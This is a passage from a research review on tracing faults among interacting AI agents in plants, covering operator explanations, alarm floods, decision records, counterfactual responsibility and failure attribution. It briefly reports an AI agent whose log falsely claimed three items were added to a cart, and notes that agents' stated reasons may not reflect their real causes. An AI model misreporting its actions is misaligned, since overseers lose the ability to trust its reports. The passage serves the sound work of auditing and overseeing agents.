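| A language-model agent issues a command (simulated factory) | Roughly 4 to 11 seconds | Only if the agent has to wait for approval |
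| A grid dispatcher monitors the network | 5-minute intervals | Yes |
| A late lot disrupts the engine plant (delivery example) | About 2 hours | Yes |

The drilling and delivery times come from invented examples, and real ones vary widely. But relays act so much faster than people that better figures would hardly change the conclusion. No wording or screen design can let a person take part in a relay's decision. A person can approve every command from a language-model agent, but the agent then works only as fast as its reviewer.

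The best reply to this objection is that a fast cascade often begins slowly and always has an aftermath. In the half hour before the collapse in Spain, a clear warning that the operators' countermeasures were raising the voltage might have helped, although nobody can say whether it would have prevented the blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a tool for this slower period. It forecasts power line overloads, which can trigger cascades, up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans while leaving them in full control.

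Even when agents negotiate within seconds, there is time to explain patterns across their decisions rather than each decision. A supervisor can't review every bid for a drilling job, but can read once a day that Machine 2 took twice as long as estimated in its bid on eight of its last ten jobs.

### Protection that needs no explanation

A safety instrumented system closes a valve when the pressure crosses a limit, whether or not anyone understands why the pressure rose. Engineers can test the limit in advance, and it protects equally well against a worn sensor, a badly trained controller and an intruder. An engineer with a limited budget could reasonably argue for spending it on tested limits before explanations.

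In the simulated process of *OperAItor*, worsening conditions first trigger an alarm, then an interlock and finally a plant stop. For fast physical dangers, the explanation should come with the alarm, when there may still be time for judgement. Making the interlock wait for someone to read an explanation would weaken its protection.

But limits catch only the failures that cross them. The boiler that makes 157 tonnes of steam instead of 100 may be well within its rating, and a false promise of delivery by 10:00 breaks no physical limit. Limits can also protect one machine at the expense of others, as some of the overvoltage trips in Spain did. After a trip, someone still has to decide whether it is safe to restart, and they can't decide that from the tested limit alone. Limits therefore greatly reduce the need for explanations during an emergency, but reduce it much less before and after.

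### Factory workers who could see the AI's reasons

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experimental result from industry on whether explanations improve people's decisions. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. An AI system gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. The analysis covered 48 workers.

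Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images. The table below gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal images.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
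| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Among the factory workers, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0 in the paper's journal version), a large difference of about one standard deviation. The workers were no slower with the heatmap.

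The AI alone reached 95.6 per cent, however, so workers with heatmaps did only slightly better than the software. Workers without heatmaps did much worse than the software because they overruled its correct predictions more often, so most of the heatmaps' benefit came from reducing this error.

There is less evidence on whether heatmaps help people catch the AI's mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on about five of the 200 images. On average, workers with heatmaps overruled 4.8 of those errors and those without overruled 4.3. The radiologists' AI also made about five errors, of which the group with heatmaps overruled roughly 2.5 and the group without overruled 2.9. That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that heatmaps help experts catch errors in general. A missing component may be easier to see than a faint lesion once a heatmap highlights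 it.

The inspection task also differs from plant control in ways that make the explanation more likely to help. A worker could check the marked spot within seconds, the image did not change, and a wrong answer did not affect the next image.

### Control rooms and alarm floods

A cascade can set off more alarms than operators can handle, which engineers call an alarm flood. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a guide for designers of accelerator control screens, warns that floods, false alarms and unclear messages can make an alarm system ineffective or even harmful. Attaching an explanation to every alarm could make this worse. *OperAItor* uses 22 alarms for one simulated process. If all of them sounded, each with a 60-word explanation, an operator would need five and a half minutes to read everything, compared with 15 seconds for a single 60-word message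 naming the common cause.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested support for operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Of the 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, 87 entered the analysis. They worked in four groups of 21 to 23 people:

- Group 1 had ordinary alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
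- Group 3 also had the procedures on screen.
- Group 4 also had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the AI panel displayed the root cause before the alarm sounded.

Each participant faced three faults. Comparing Groups 3 and 4 shows what the AI system added:

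| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time to recovery | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Lower | Lower | No clear difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No difference | Lower | No clear difference |
| Error rate | No difference | No difference | No clear difference |

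The AI system made participants faster in the two simpler situations. In the alarm flood, its only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms, which does not by itself affect the reactor. Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should not rely too heavily on such systems in complex situations.

Filtering the alarms helped during the flood. Group 2 had a lower error rate than Group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), although its adjustments were less accurate. The lower error rate needs confirmation, because Amazu and colleagues report 96 statistical tests across all the groups, and about five of those would look significant by chance if the tools had no effect.

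The finding that AI did not help in the flood is also uncertain. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of explanation. The AI system combined early detection, a description of consequences and shorter instructions, and participants might have done just as well with the instructions alone.

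*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) better isolated one kind of explanation. In two experiments, some participants learned about a specific weakness of the AI assisting them, while others used the same kind of assistance without this information. The informed participants performed better, especially when the AI made errors, and trusted the AI no less after using it. For a boiler controller, such an explanation might be "This system has not been trained on feedwater below 5 °C." Operators can read it before a shift, so it takes no time during an emergency.

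Explanations may also reduce workload. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, showed 11 experienced controllers and 10 students AI solutions to conflicts between aircraft, with and without a heatmap of alternative routes. Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heatmap, and both groups were more willing to use the AI. But this willingness helps only if the AI's advice is good, and the study's hypotheses concerned workload and acceptance, not whether participants could catch bad advice. The paper also cites earlier work in which explanations were most useful when controllers disagreed with the AI or had to document a decision, but could add to their workload when they already agreed.

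Research with working plant operators is scarcer. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, visited two industrial sites and asked 14 control-room operators to compare explanations, rate their satisfaction and predict what the model would do. This is a sensible way to find out which explanations operators understand, but it doesn't show whether the explanations would help them run the plant better.

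### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

The strongest objection to explanations is that they may lead people to accept a faulty decision they would otherwise have questioned. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Wrong explanations did harm even when the advice was correct, because people learned faulty reasoning from them and did worse at the task afterwards. In a plant, an operator who wrongly learns from a system that high pressure usually means a stuck valve might still look for a stuck valve long after someone has corrected the software.

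Language-model agents have a similar problem with their traces, the running accounts of what they did and why. A trace may not reflect the model's actual reasons, and it can also get facts wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two of them.

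For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The results below are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

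People found errors faster but were not clearly more accurate, and those who missed an error felt surer that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the true effect on accuracy could be a useful improvement or a slight decline. The rise in misplaced confidence is a larger effect, which is worrying because a confident operator has less reason to phone the neighbouring plant and check. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

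More activity does not guarantee better checking either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the number of defects they found varied considerably. A log of an operator opening every screen is therefore weak evidence of effective supervision.

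Supervision also takes people's time, and the amount is hard to predict from an AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the other's. A plant that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more checking.

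However, the danger of an explanation depends on how people use it and how easily they can check it. The review *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that rich explanations can increase overreliance even when they are wrong, and that time pressure can make people search only for evidence that fits the explanation. It also reports that asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance. A control-room screen could prompt the operator for a suspected cause first, at least when there are minutes to spare. It could also attach a test to each explanation. "The demand estimate is wrong because meter 4 is frozen" is much safer when followed by an instruction to compare meter 4 with the pressure gauge beside it.

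No known experiment has had plant operators use explanations to contain a failure spreading between agents, so these remedies remain untested in that situation. In the closest study, *DiLLS* (2026), participants looked for failures in the records of language-model agents that had worked as a team. A layered summary of the agents' behaviour helped them find more failures within a fixed time, 3.67 on average. But the runs had already finished, and no physical process was getting worse while the participants read.

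A direct test would link at least two simulated plants, start the fault in one and let its effects appear in the other. Operators could work with alarms alone, with a decision record, or with a record and a generated explanation that is sometimes wrong. The test would mainly measure whether they isolated the right agent, how long it took and how much production they lost. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the usual 80 per cent probability would require about 64 operators per group, roughly three times as many as Amazu and colleagues had.

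## How to trace a chain of decisions and find the agent responsible

To find the agent responsible for a failure, investigators must reconstruct the decisions that led to it and judge which of them changed the outcome. Good records make the reconstruction possible. The judgement is harder because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if an agent had decided differently.

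In a hypothetical example, two dosing agents, A and B, fill a mixing tank that overflows above 100 litres. Each normally adds 40 litres, but one morning A adds 60 and B adds 50, and the tank overflows.

### Why explaining each model is not enough

Many explanation tools use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. For agent A, such a tool might attribute all 20 extra litres to a high demand forecast, and for B all 10. Both attributions could be accurate without showing whether the forecast was right or why the tank overflowed. It overflowed because of the total volume, which neither model calculated. A's model has no input for B's dose, and 60 litres alone would have fitted easily.

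Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) make a similar distinction in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a review of 105 studies. Explainable AI gives insight into a model, while what they call self-explainability means that a whole technical system explains its behaviour to a particular audience. This may not require examining the model's internals. They found that most self-explainability approaches are still concepts with few practical implementations, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

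Feature attribution can therefore wait until engineers have traced what each agent received and from whom.

### A decision record, field by field

In the example, the forecast came from a neighbouring plant that uses the mixture. A flow meter there had frozen, so the plant's forecasting agent predicted a demand of 110 litres instead of 80. A useful record of A's decision would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
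|---|---|---|
| Record number | A-0417 | Refer to this decision from other records |
| Agent and version | Dosing agent A, program 3.2, settings 18 | Run the same software again |
| Time | 10:12:05.2, clock accurate to 0.1 seconds | Put events in order |
| Inputs and senders | Forecast F-0932 from the neighbouring plant, 110 litres; level reading L-5518, tank empty | See what A knew and look up the sources |
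| Limits in force | At most 80 litres per dose | Check whether A broke a rule |
| Normal action | 40 litres | Calculate what would have happened otherwise |
| Decision | 60 litres | Compare the choice with the inputs |
| Approval | None required | See whether a person took part and what the screen showed |
| Measured result | 60 litres through valve 1 by 10:12:50 | Check that the equipment obeyed |

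The recorded result of a command should come from a separate flow meter, because a valve can stick after an agent has given the right command. The software around the agent should write the record, so that an error in the agent does not corrupt it.

A language-model agent needs a longer record that includes its exact instructions, the documents it retrieved, the replies from its tools and the contents of its memory. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for an audit trail that links each claim an agent makes to its evidence, the agent's intermediate conclusions, the operation that changed them, and the cause of the change, such as a prompt, a tool's output or another agent's message. The paper argues that current multi-agent systems have no reliable trail of this kind and explains why that matters, but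 it is a position paper and does not count the systems that lack one.

Software can check records for completeness before anyone acts on a decision. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends corrections for machining titanium rotor blades. One agent plans the work, another does calculations using fixed tools, and a third retrieves technical knowledge. A critic agent then checks that the recommendation is physically plausible, within safety limits and linked to its sources. If the checks fail, the critic sends the work back or refers it to a person.

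In tests with data from 16 blades, this arrangement raised the share of successful tool calls by up to 87.5 percentage points over a single model with the same tools. The tests measured whether the software ran the right calculations but did not examine whether engineers could later trace a fault through the records. A check at the time of the decision still makes sense, because nobody can recover a missing input a month later.

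### Following an alarm back to its origin

The input field turns separate records into a graph. Each reading, decision and alarm is a node, and an arrow runs from every input to the decision that used it. An investigator follows the arrows backwards:

1. The overflow alarm leads to the level reading that set it off.
2. A plant diagram shows which valves feed the tank, and so leads to the doses from A and B.
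3. The records of both doses list forecast F-0932 as an input.
4. The record of the forecast lists a reading from the frozen flow meter.
5. An engineer compares the meter with a second instrument and finds the fault.

The search ends at the earliest item that is wrong even though everything it relied on was right. A and B both chose the wrong dose for the true demand, but they responded sensibly to the forecast. The forecasting agent also calculated correctly, using readings from a frozen meter. Stopping at A, the agent with the larger dose, would have left the meter frozen and the next batch at risk.

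The message logs alone do not link the valves to the tank level. *Semantics-Enabled System Transparency* (Schreiberhuber, 2024), a doctoral research proposal, derives such links from a map of the installation and cause-and-effect rules that experts write in advance. A database query then returns the path from a root cause to the event that needs explaining. For example, a car may charge slowly because the charging station has cut its power to protect a local transformer.

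A small test on electric-car charging showed the method was feasible, but tests of its accuracy and scale were still to come. The method depends on expert rules, which is a particular limitation for cascades because the query cannot return a path the experts did not foresee.

### Context Graph in a simulated radio network

Most events that happen shortly before an alarm have nothing to do with it. *Context Graph* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can separate the causes from the coincidences. The agents in the study control a mobile radio network rather than a factory, but the problem is similar. One type of agent sets the cells' transmitting power, and another divides each cell's capacity among users. A change in one cell alters conditions in its neighbours.

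The graph has seven types of node: cells, agents, network slices (shares of the network for particular services), measurements, policies, alarms and decisions. Arrows lead to each decision from the policy and measurements it was based on, and from the decision to its possible effects.

The software draws a candidate arrow from a decision to a later measurement only where physics allows an influence. A change in capacity can affect only its own cell, while a change in power can also affect neighbouring cells. A model of the radio network then calculates what the measurement would have been without the decision. If the difference from the actual measurement exceeds a threshold, the software marks the arrow as causal and stores the size of the effect.

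One simulated chain ran as follows:

| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 294.0 | Cell 10 reports heavy traffic |
| 294.4 | The power agent raises the transmitting power of cell 10 |
| 295.0 | Interference has lowered the signal quality in cell 2 by 1.2 decibels |
| 295.9 | The capacity agent in cell 2 shifts capacity to urgent traffic, as its policy requires |
| 296.0 | Ordinary traffic in cell 2 has lost 7.1 megabits per second |
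| 296.1 | An alarm reports that service in cell 2 is below the agreed level |

The operator traces the alarm back to the power decision in four steps, going first to the last measurement, then to the capacity decision, then to the earlier measurement of signal quality, and finally to the change in power. Someone who looked only at cell 2 would probably have blamed the capacity agent.

To measure accuracy, Wang's team replayed the simulation without each candidate decision and recorded which measurements changed. They report precision, the share of claimed causes that are real, and recall, the share of real causes that the method finds. Methods that relied only on timing or on the size of a fluctuation had precision below 10 per cent. The counterfactual method reached 87.3 per cent precision and 86.6 per cent recall when its radio model had a typical error of 2 decibels. When traffic data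 arrived a minute late, precision stayed above 83 per cent. When the model had a severe error of 8 decibels, performance fell to about 50 per cent.

In this simulation, more than nine in ten of the causes chosen by timing were false, which is a warning to anyone who reconstructs a failure from a list of time-stamped events. The better method is still far from certain over a long chain. If its errors are independent, the probability that both verified causes in the example are correct is 0.873² = 76 per cent. For a chain of five causes, the probability that all are correct falls to 51 per cent.

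These results come from a network of simulated cells, where the replays provide a correct answer to check against, which no working network has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that on a live network a verified cause could reflect a bias in the model rather than a physical effect. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a query took about 0.005 milliseconds in a graph of 45,000 nodes and testing all the candidate causes there took two seconds.

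### Root causes on production lines

Few factories have an accurate simulator of every machine, so root-cause software often works from past measurements instead. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system of this kind that is going into service at a Bosch plant in South Carolina. The plant grinds oxygen sensors at 18 robot stations, using up to 12 types of grinding in sequence. About 4 per cent of production is scrapped, which costs roughly 15 million dollars a year.

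In CausalPulse, a planner chooses which of several agents to run. One agent cleans the data, one looks for abnormal parts, one learns a graph of causes from past measurements, and one ranks the likely causes of each abnormal part. Rules from the plant's experts exclude impossible causal links from the graph. For example, a measurement taken after the fourth grind cannot have caused a setting in the third.

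The headline success rate of 98.73 per cent at Bosch is easy to misread:

| What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|
| The system runs the right steps, tools and agents and reuses earlier results properly | 98.73% |
| The cause ranked first is a true one | 44% |
| At least one of the top two is a true cause | 65% |
| At least one of the top three is a true cause | 73% |
| Share of named causes that are true (precision) | 46% |
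| Share of true causes that the system names (recall) | 40% |

The system nearly always follows its procedure correctly, but its top-ranked cause is wrong more than half the time. An engineer who checked the top three would find at least one true cause in almost three out of four cases. That could save time on a line with 26 measured variables if each check is quick.

Even these figures depend on debatable labels. People inspected each abnormal part and marked the variables that had changed at that moment, but those changes may be symptoms of an earlier problem. Shyalika and colleagues do not report how accurate a simpler method is on the same data, and they compare CausalPulse with other industrial assistants only by features. A full diagnosis took about 53 seconds, which is fast enough to investigate scrap but about twice as long as the Spanish grid took to collapse.

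A simpler rule needs no language model. Experts draw a graph of which sensor readings can influence which others, and software records when each reading first became abnormal. An abnormal reading is a possible root cause if no reading upstream of it became abnormal earlier. In a 2025 simulation of a pick-and-place line with two robots, three conveyor belts and several cameras, this rule ranked the right cause first for three of four faults: an air leak in one gripper, an air leak in the other, and parts of the wrong size. For the fourth, a missing insert, the right cause was not among its top three suggestions.

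The result of three out of four is only a demonstration, and the test did not compare the rule with another method or use data from a real line. The rule also requires a graph that has no loops and never changes, and every cause must be visible to some sensor. But a maintenance worker can follow each step of the reasoning on a drawing of the line.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A trace shows how decisions are connected, but several agents may have contributed to the same failure. The usual test is counterfactual. An investigator replaces one agent's action with what that agent would normally do, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the failure still occurs. For the tank, the normal action is a dose of 40 litres.

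| Dose from A | Dose from B | Total | Total if A adds 40 | Total if B adds 40 | Whose extra dose was necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 110 | 90 | 100 | Both |
| 70 | 50 | 120 | 90 | 110 | Only A's |
| 70 | 70 | 140 | 110 | 110 | Neither |

The tank can hold 100 litres. With 60 litres from A and 50 from B, a normal dose from either agent would have prevented the overflow. With 70 from A and 50 from B, B still added too much, but the tank would have overflowed even if B had given a normal dose. Only a normal dose from A would have prevented it.

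The test fails when both agents add 70 litres instead of the normal 40. The tank would still have overflowed if only one of them had added the normal dose, so the test finds neither responsible. But if both had added the normal dose, the total would have been 80 litres and the tank would not have overflowed.

When two agents both contribute to an overflow, Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, can divide the responsibility between them. An analyst starts with both agents behaving normally, switches them one at a time to what they actually did, and attributes the overflow to the agent whose switch causes it. The analyst then repeats this in the other order and averages the results to get each agent's share.

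With doses of 70 and 70, whichever agent switches first causes the overflow by raising the total from 80 to 110. Each agent is responsible in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of one half. With 70 for A and 50 for B, A causes the overflow in both orders, because B's switch alone raises the total only to 90. A gets a share of 1 and B gets 0. With 60 and 50, whichever agent switches second causes the overflow, so each again gets one half.

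Equal shares can thus describe two different situations. After doses of 60 and 50, correcting either agent would prevent a repeat, but after 70 and 70 an engineer has to correct both. Someone planning a repair should look at the table of totals as well as the shares.

The result also depends on what counts as normal. Suppose B's normal dose were 45 litres instead of 40. If B had added that amount instead of 50 litres, the tank would have held 105 litres, including A's 60. This five-litre change in a reference value chosen by the engineers would shift the blame from an equal split to A alone. The engineers should therefore agree on normal actions before an incident, when nobody yet knows whom the choice will favour.

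Dividing the blame between A and B doesn't reveal the frozen meter either. Both agents raised their doses because of the same forecast, and with a correct forecast both would have added 40 litres. A Shapley calculation can only distribute responsibility among the candidates it is given, so the trace has to come first.

### A degree of responsibility for physical systems

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, extend this reasoning to agents that make a series of decisions. They model the agents and their surroundings as a set of states, with a known probability of moving from one state to another after each combination of actions. Some states are unsafe, such as two cars in the same place. After a recorded accident, the calculation has five steps:

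1. Take the recorded state at one moment, t.
2. Let a group of agents, Y, replace their actions at that moment with the ones that make an accident least likely. The other agents do what they really did.
3. From the next moment on, let every agent act as safely as possible, and calculate the remaining probability of an accident, r(t, Y).
4. Add these probabilities over all moments to get u(Y).
5. Use Shapley values to divide the reduction in u among the agents, and scale the shares so that they add up to 1.

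The scaled share is the agent's degree of responsibility:

ψᵢ = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)

Here φᵢ is the average change in u when agent i joins the safe group, over all the orders in which the agents could join.

Step 2 compares each agent's action with the safest action rather than the usual one, which changes who is responsible for the tank's overflow. Suppose A added 70 litres and B added 50, but each could have added nothing. A could have prevented the overflow by adding nothing, which would have left 50 litres in the tank, and so could B, which would have left 70. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of one half, whereas the comparison with normal doses made A solely responsible. If the recipe requires at least 40 litres from each agent, the safest dose equals the normal one and A is again solely responsible.

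Both answers are defensible. The safest action is a suitable standard for an agent that could predict the danger, but it seems harsh for B, which added only slightly more than usual and had no way of knowing A's dose.

Niu and colleagues applied the method to three types of road accident from US government records, which they rebuilt in a driving simulator:

| Accident | Degree of responsibility | Calculation time |
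|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another drives alongside | The car 1, the other car 0 | 3.0 seconds |
| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while another vehicle travels in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, other vehicle 0 | 88.5 seconds |
| A vehicle joins a highway and hits a truck | Joining vehicle 1, truck 0 | 1.6 seconds |

The results seem sensible, but there are only three of them, and Niu and colleagues did not compare them with the judgements of accident investigators. Several assumptions would also be hard to meet in a plant:

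- The method needs a complete record of the agents' joint states and a reliable model of what would have followed from other actions. In the road tests, every vehicle always moved exactly as intended.
- An unsafe state is permanent. This suits a collision, but not a pressure that rises above its limit and falls again.
- All agents cooperate for safety after the moment under examination, although real agents might have gone on making mistakes.
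- At least one agent must have been able to lower the risk. If none could, every φ is zero and the formula has no answer. A burst pipe would be such a case.

The number of groups to examine doubles with every extra agent. With 20 agents, calculating each agent's share of responsibility requires examining over half a million groups. Niu and colleagues offer two shortcuts, but cascades create difficulties for both.

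One shortcut considers only agents that could have lowered the risk by changing their own action while all other agents' actions stayed the same. If A and B have each added 70 litres and each must add at least 40, this shortcut excludes both, even though Shapley values were meant to handle this case.

The other shortcut ignores distant agents, on the assumption that influence fades exponentially with distance. Cars far from a crash rarely influence it, but in a ring of plants that each amplify a shortage, a distant plant can have more influence than a near one. Niu and colleagues say that handling a pile-up after one car brakes sharply would require further work, so their method is better suited to a single failure with a few nearby participants than to the long chains where tracing is hardest.

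### Failed teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents leave long message logs, so a seemingly easier way to find the agent responsible for a failure is to have another model identify it from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this approach. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, some built by hand and some generated by software, each labeled with the source of the failure. The tasks come from general computing work rather than industrial control.

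Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than identifying the step that caused it. In a log with four agents and 40 messages, a random guess picks the right agent 25 per cent of the time and the right message 2.5 per cent. Engineers usually need to know the step, because an agent may have made thirty sound decisions and one bad one. Even when identifying only the agent, the best method in *Who Broke the System?* is right a little over half the time. That is accurate enough to suggest where to look first, but not to switch off an agent automatically or settle a dispute over damages.

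*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists other, later approaches that convert flat logs into causal graphs, deliberately insert errors to create examples with known answers, or adapt statistical methods for locating software bugs. A tool that learns from obvious inserted errors may do worse on plant faults such as a frozen meter that still gives a plausible reading.

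The labels can be questionable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that evaluates attribution from several perspectives. The tank example shows why this could be needed. With doses of 60 and 50, a label naming only A would be arbitrary, and a tool that named B would lose credit for an equally good answer.

Automatic judgements may still help people search for errors. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turned logs into a flowchart and used a language model to rate each task's output. Eight users preferred this to raw logs and a commercial dashboard, but the study did not measure whether they found errors faster or more accurately.

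### Why an agent's stated reasons may not be its causes

Investigators can also ask a language-model agent why it acted, but its answer may be wrong. Suppose B is such an agent and replies, "I added 50 litres because the forecast was high." The model produces this reply the same way it produces any other text, by continuing from the words in front of it, and nothing in that process ensures that the reply names the input that changed the dose. A high forecast is a good reason to add more, so the model could give that answer even if the real cause was an old note in its memory that said "add 10 litres extra".

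A model's text can also differ from the information inside it. Li and colleagues cite studies of models' internal activity that found signals about whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. They conclude that it is hard to tell from this activity whether a model holds a claim to be true, merely repeats it or has made it up. This is only indirect support for caution about the reasons agents give for their actions, and it does not show how often those reasons are wrong.

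A better test is to change the supposed cause and run the agent again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the position in its title that such a test is necessary. An engineer would restore B's original instructions and memory, replace the forecast of 110 litres with 80, and leave everything else unchanged. If B still adds 50 litres, the high forecast was not necessary for its decision. If the engineer instead deletes the old note and B adds 40 litres, the note was necessary for that decision.

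One run is not enough when outputs vary randomly. If B adds 50 litres in 70 per cent of runs, whatever the forecast, a single run with the lower forecast would produce a different dose 30 per cent of the time, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the forecast had caused the original one. Twenty runs with each forecast would give about 14 doses of 50 litres in both groups and make this mistake much less likely. If the lower forecast instead reduced the share from 70 to 20 per cent, the counts would be about 14 and 4.

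A language model can help design such tests while a simulator supplies the evidence. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model connected to a driving simulator. The model could remove a vehicle or change its actions, observe what the other vehicles did, and write an explanation from several rounds of results.

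In ten traffic scenarios with five language models, this approach raised the rated correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7 per cent for every model. For four of the five, it also improved predictions of a vehicle's goal by 23 per cent. Another language model rated the explanations and made the predictions, so people still need to confirm the gains. The approach is promising because its explanations start from observed changes in behaviour, but they can only be as accurate as the simulator.

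A decision record should keep the agent's stated reason in a separate field from the inputs and the measured result. Investigators can use that reason to help choose what to test.

### Missing records, clocks, loops and trade secrets

The methods above need data that real plants often lack, as the investigators of the Spanish blackout found. Agents add difficulties of their own.

When an agent keeps no log, software can sometimes infer its decision from the effect. For example, if the flow through valve 2 jumps at 10:12, agent B probably ordered a dose. The Context Graph software does this for radio agents, whose makers record decisions in their own formats or not at all. Inference can get the time or size of a decision wrong, so Wang and colleagues suggest that operators treat inferred decisions as provisional and give them less weight than recorded ones.

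Complete logs also grow quickly. The largest simulated radio network, with 24 cells, produced about 45,000 nodes in half an hour, a rate of about 2.2 million a day. Deleting everything older than a month could remove the record of how a slow failure began. A sensible compromise is to summarise routine measurements and keep whole chains of decisions, although software may be unable to identify which measurements are routine until something goes wrong.

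Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Investigators can put two events in order from their timestamps only if the gap between them is larger than the two clock errors combined. In the radio example, the capacity decision was timestamped 0.142 seconds before the measurement of its effect. If each clock could be wrong by 0.1 seconds, the measurement might have come first. Reference numbers reduce the problem. A's record lists forecast F-0932 as an input, so the forecast must have come before the dose, even if the timestamps show the opposite order. This doesn't help with physical effects, such as a rising tank level, because they have no reference numbers.

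Feedback loops make a backward trace go in circles. In the ring of three plants, a shortage at the foundry leads back to the remelting plant, then to the machining plant, and then to the foundry again. Engineers can avoid this by giving each plant a separate node for every time step, so the foundry on Monday and the foundry on Thursday are different nodes. All the arrows then run forward in time, and the trace ends at the earliest recorded deviation.

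That deviation may be a poor explanation, however. If each plant amplifies what it receives by a factor of 1.1, a deviation of 1 per cent grows past 10 per cent after 25 steps. The original 1 per cent was probably ordinary variation, and without it another small disturbance would have grown the same way. The engineers should then look for the plant whose reaction makes the loop unstable, even if the deviation began elsewhere.

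The hardest gap to close may be between companies. The neighbouring plant could refuse to hand over its forecast record because the record reveals production volumes. Wang's team propose a standard format in which radio agents from different makers would report what triggered a decision, what the agent did and what it acted on. They leave open the minimum set of fields needed to test causes. Schreiberhuber suggests adapting explanations to each user's access rights, so that a customer might learn that a meter had failed without seeing its readings.

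Companies could also exchange digital fingerprints of their records at the time of each decision. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. After a failure, an independent investigator could read the full record in confidence and check it against the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering, though not a record that was false from the start.

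Counterfactual tests are harder to share, because they require the other company's agent as well as its data. The neighbouring plant could rerun its forecasting agent with a correct meter reading and report only the new forecast. But the plant might owe compensation if the test showed that its forecast caused the overflow, so the investigator would need to supervise or repeat it.

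## Engineering safeguards that stop a faulty decision from spreading

Tracing a faulty decision helps engineers fix its cause, but usually only after the damage is done. Engineers can also build safeguards that prevent or contain a failure before anyone knows its cause. These safeguards can act on a single agent's commands, the messages between agents, or the links between machines and plants. They can also determine who controls a plant once other protection has failed.

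### Limits on a single agent

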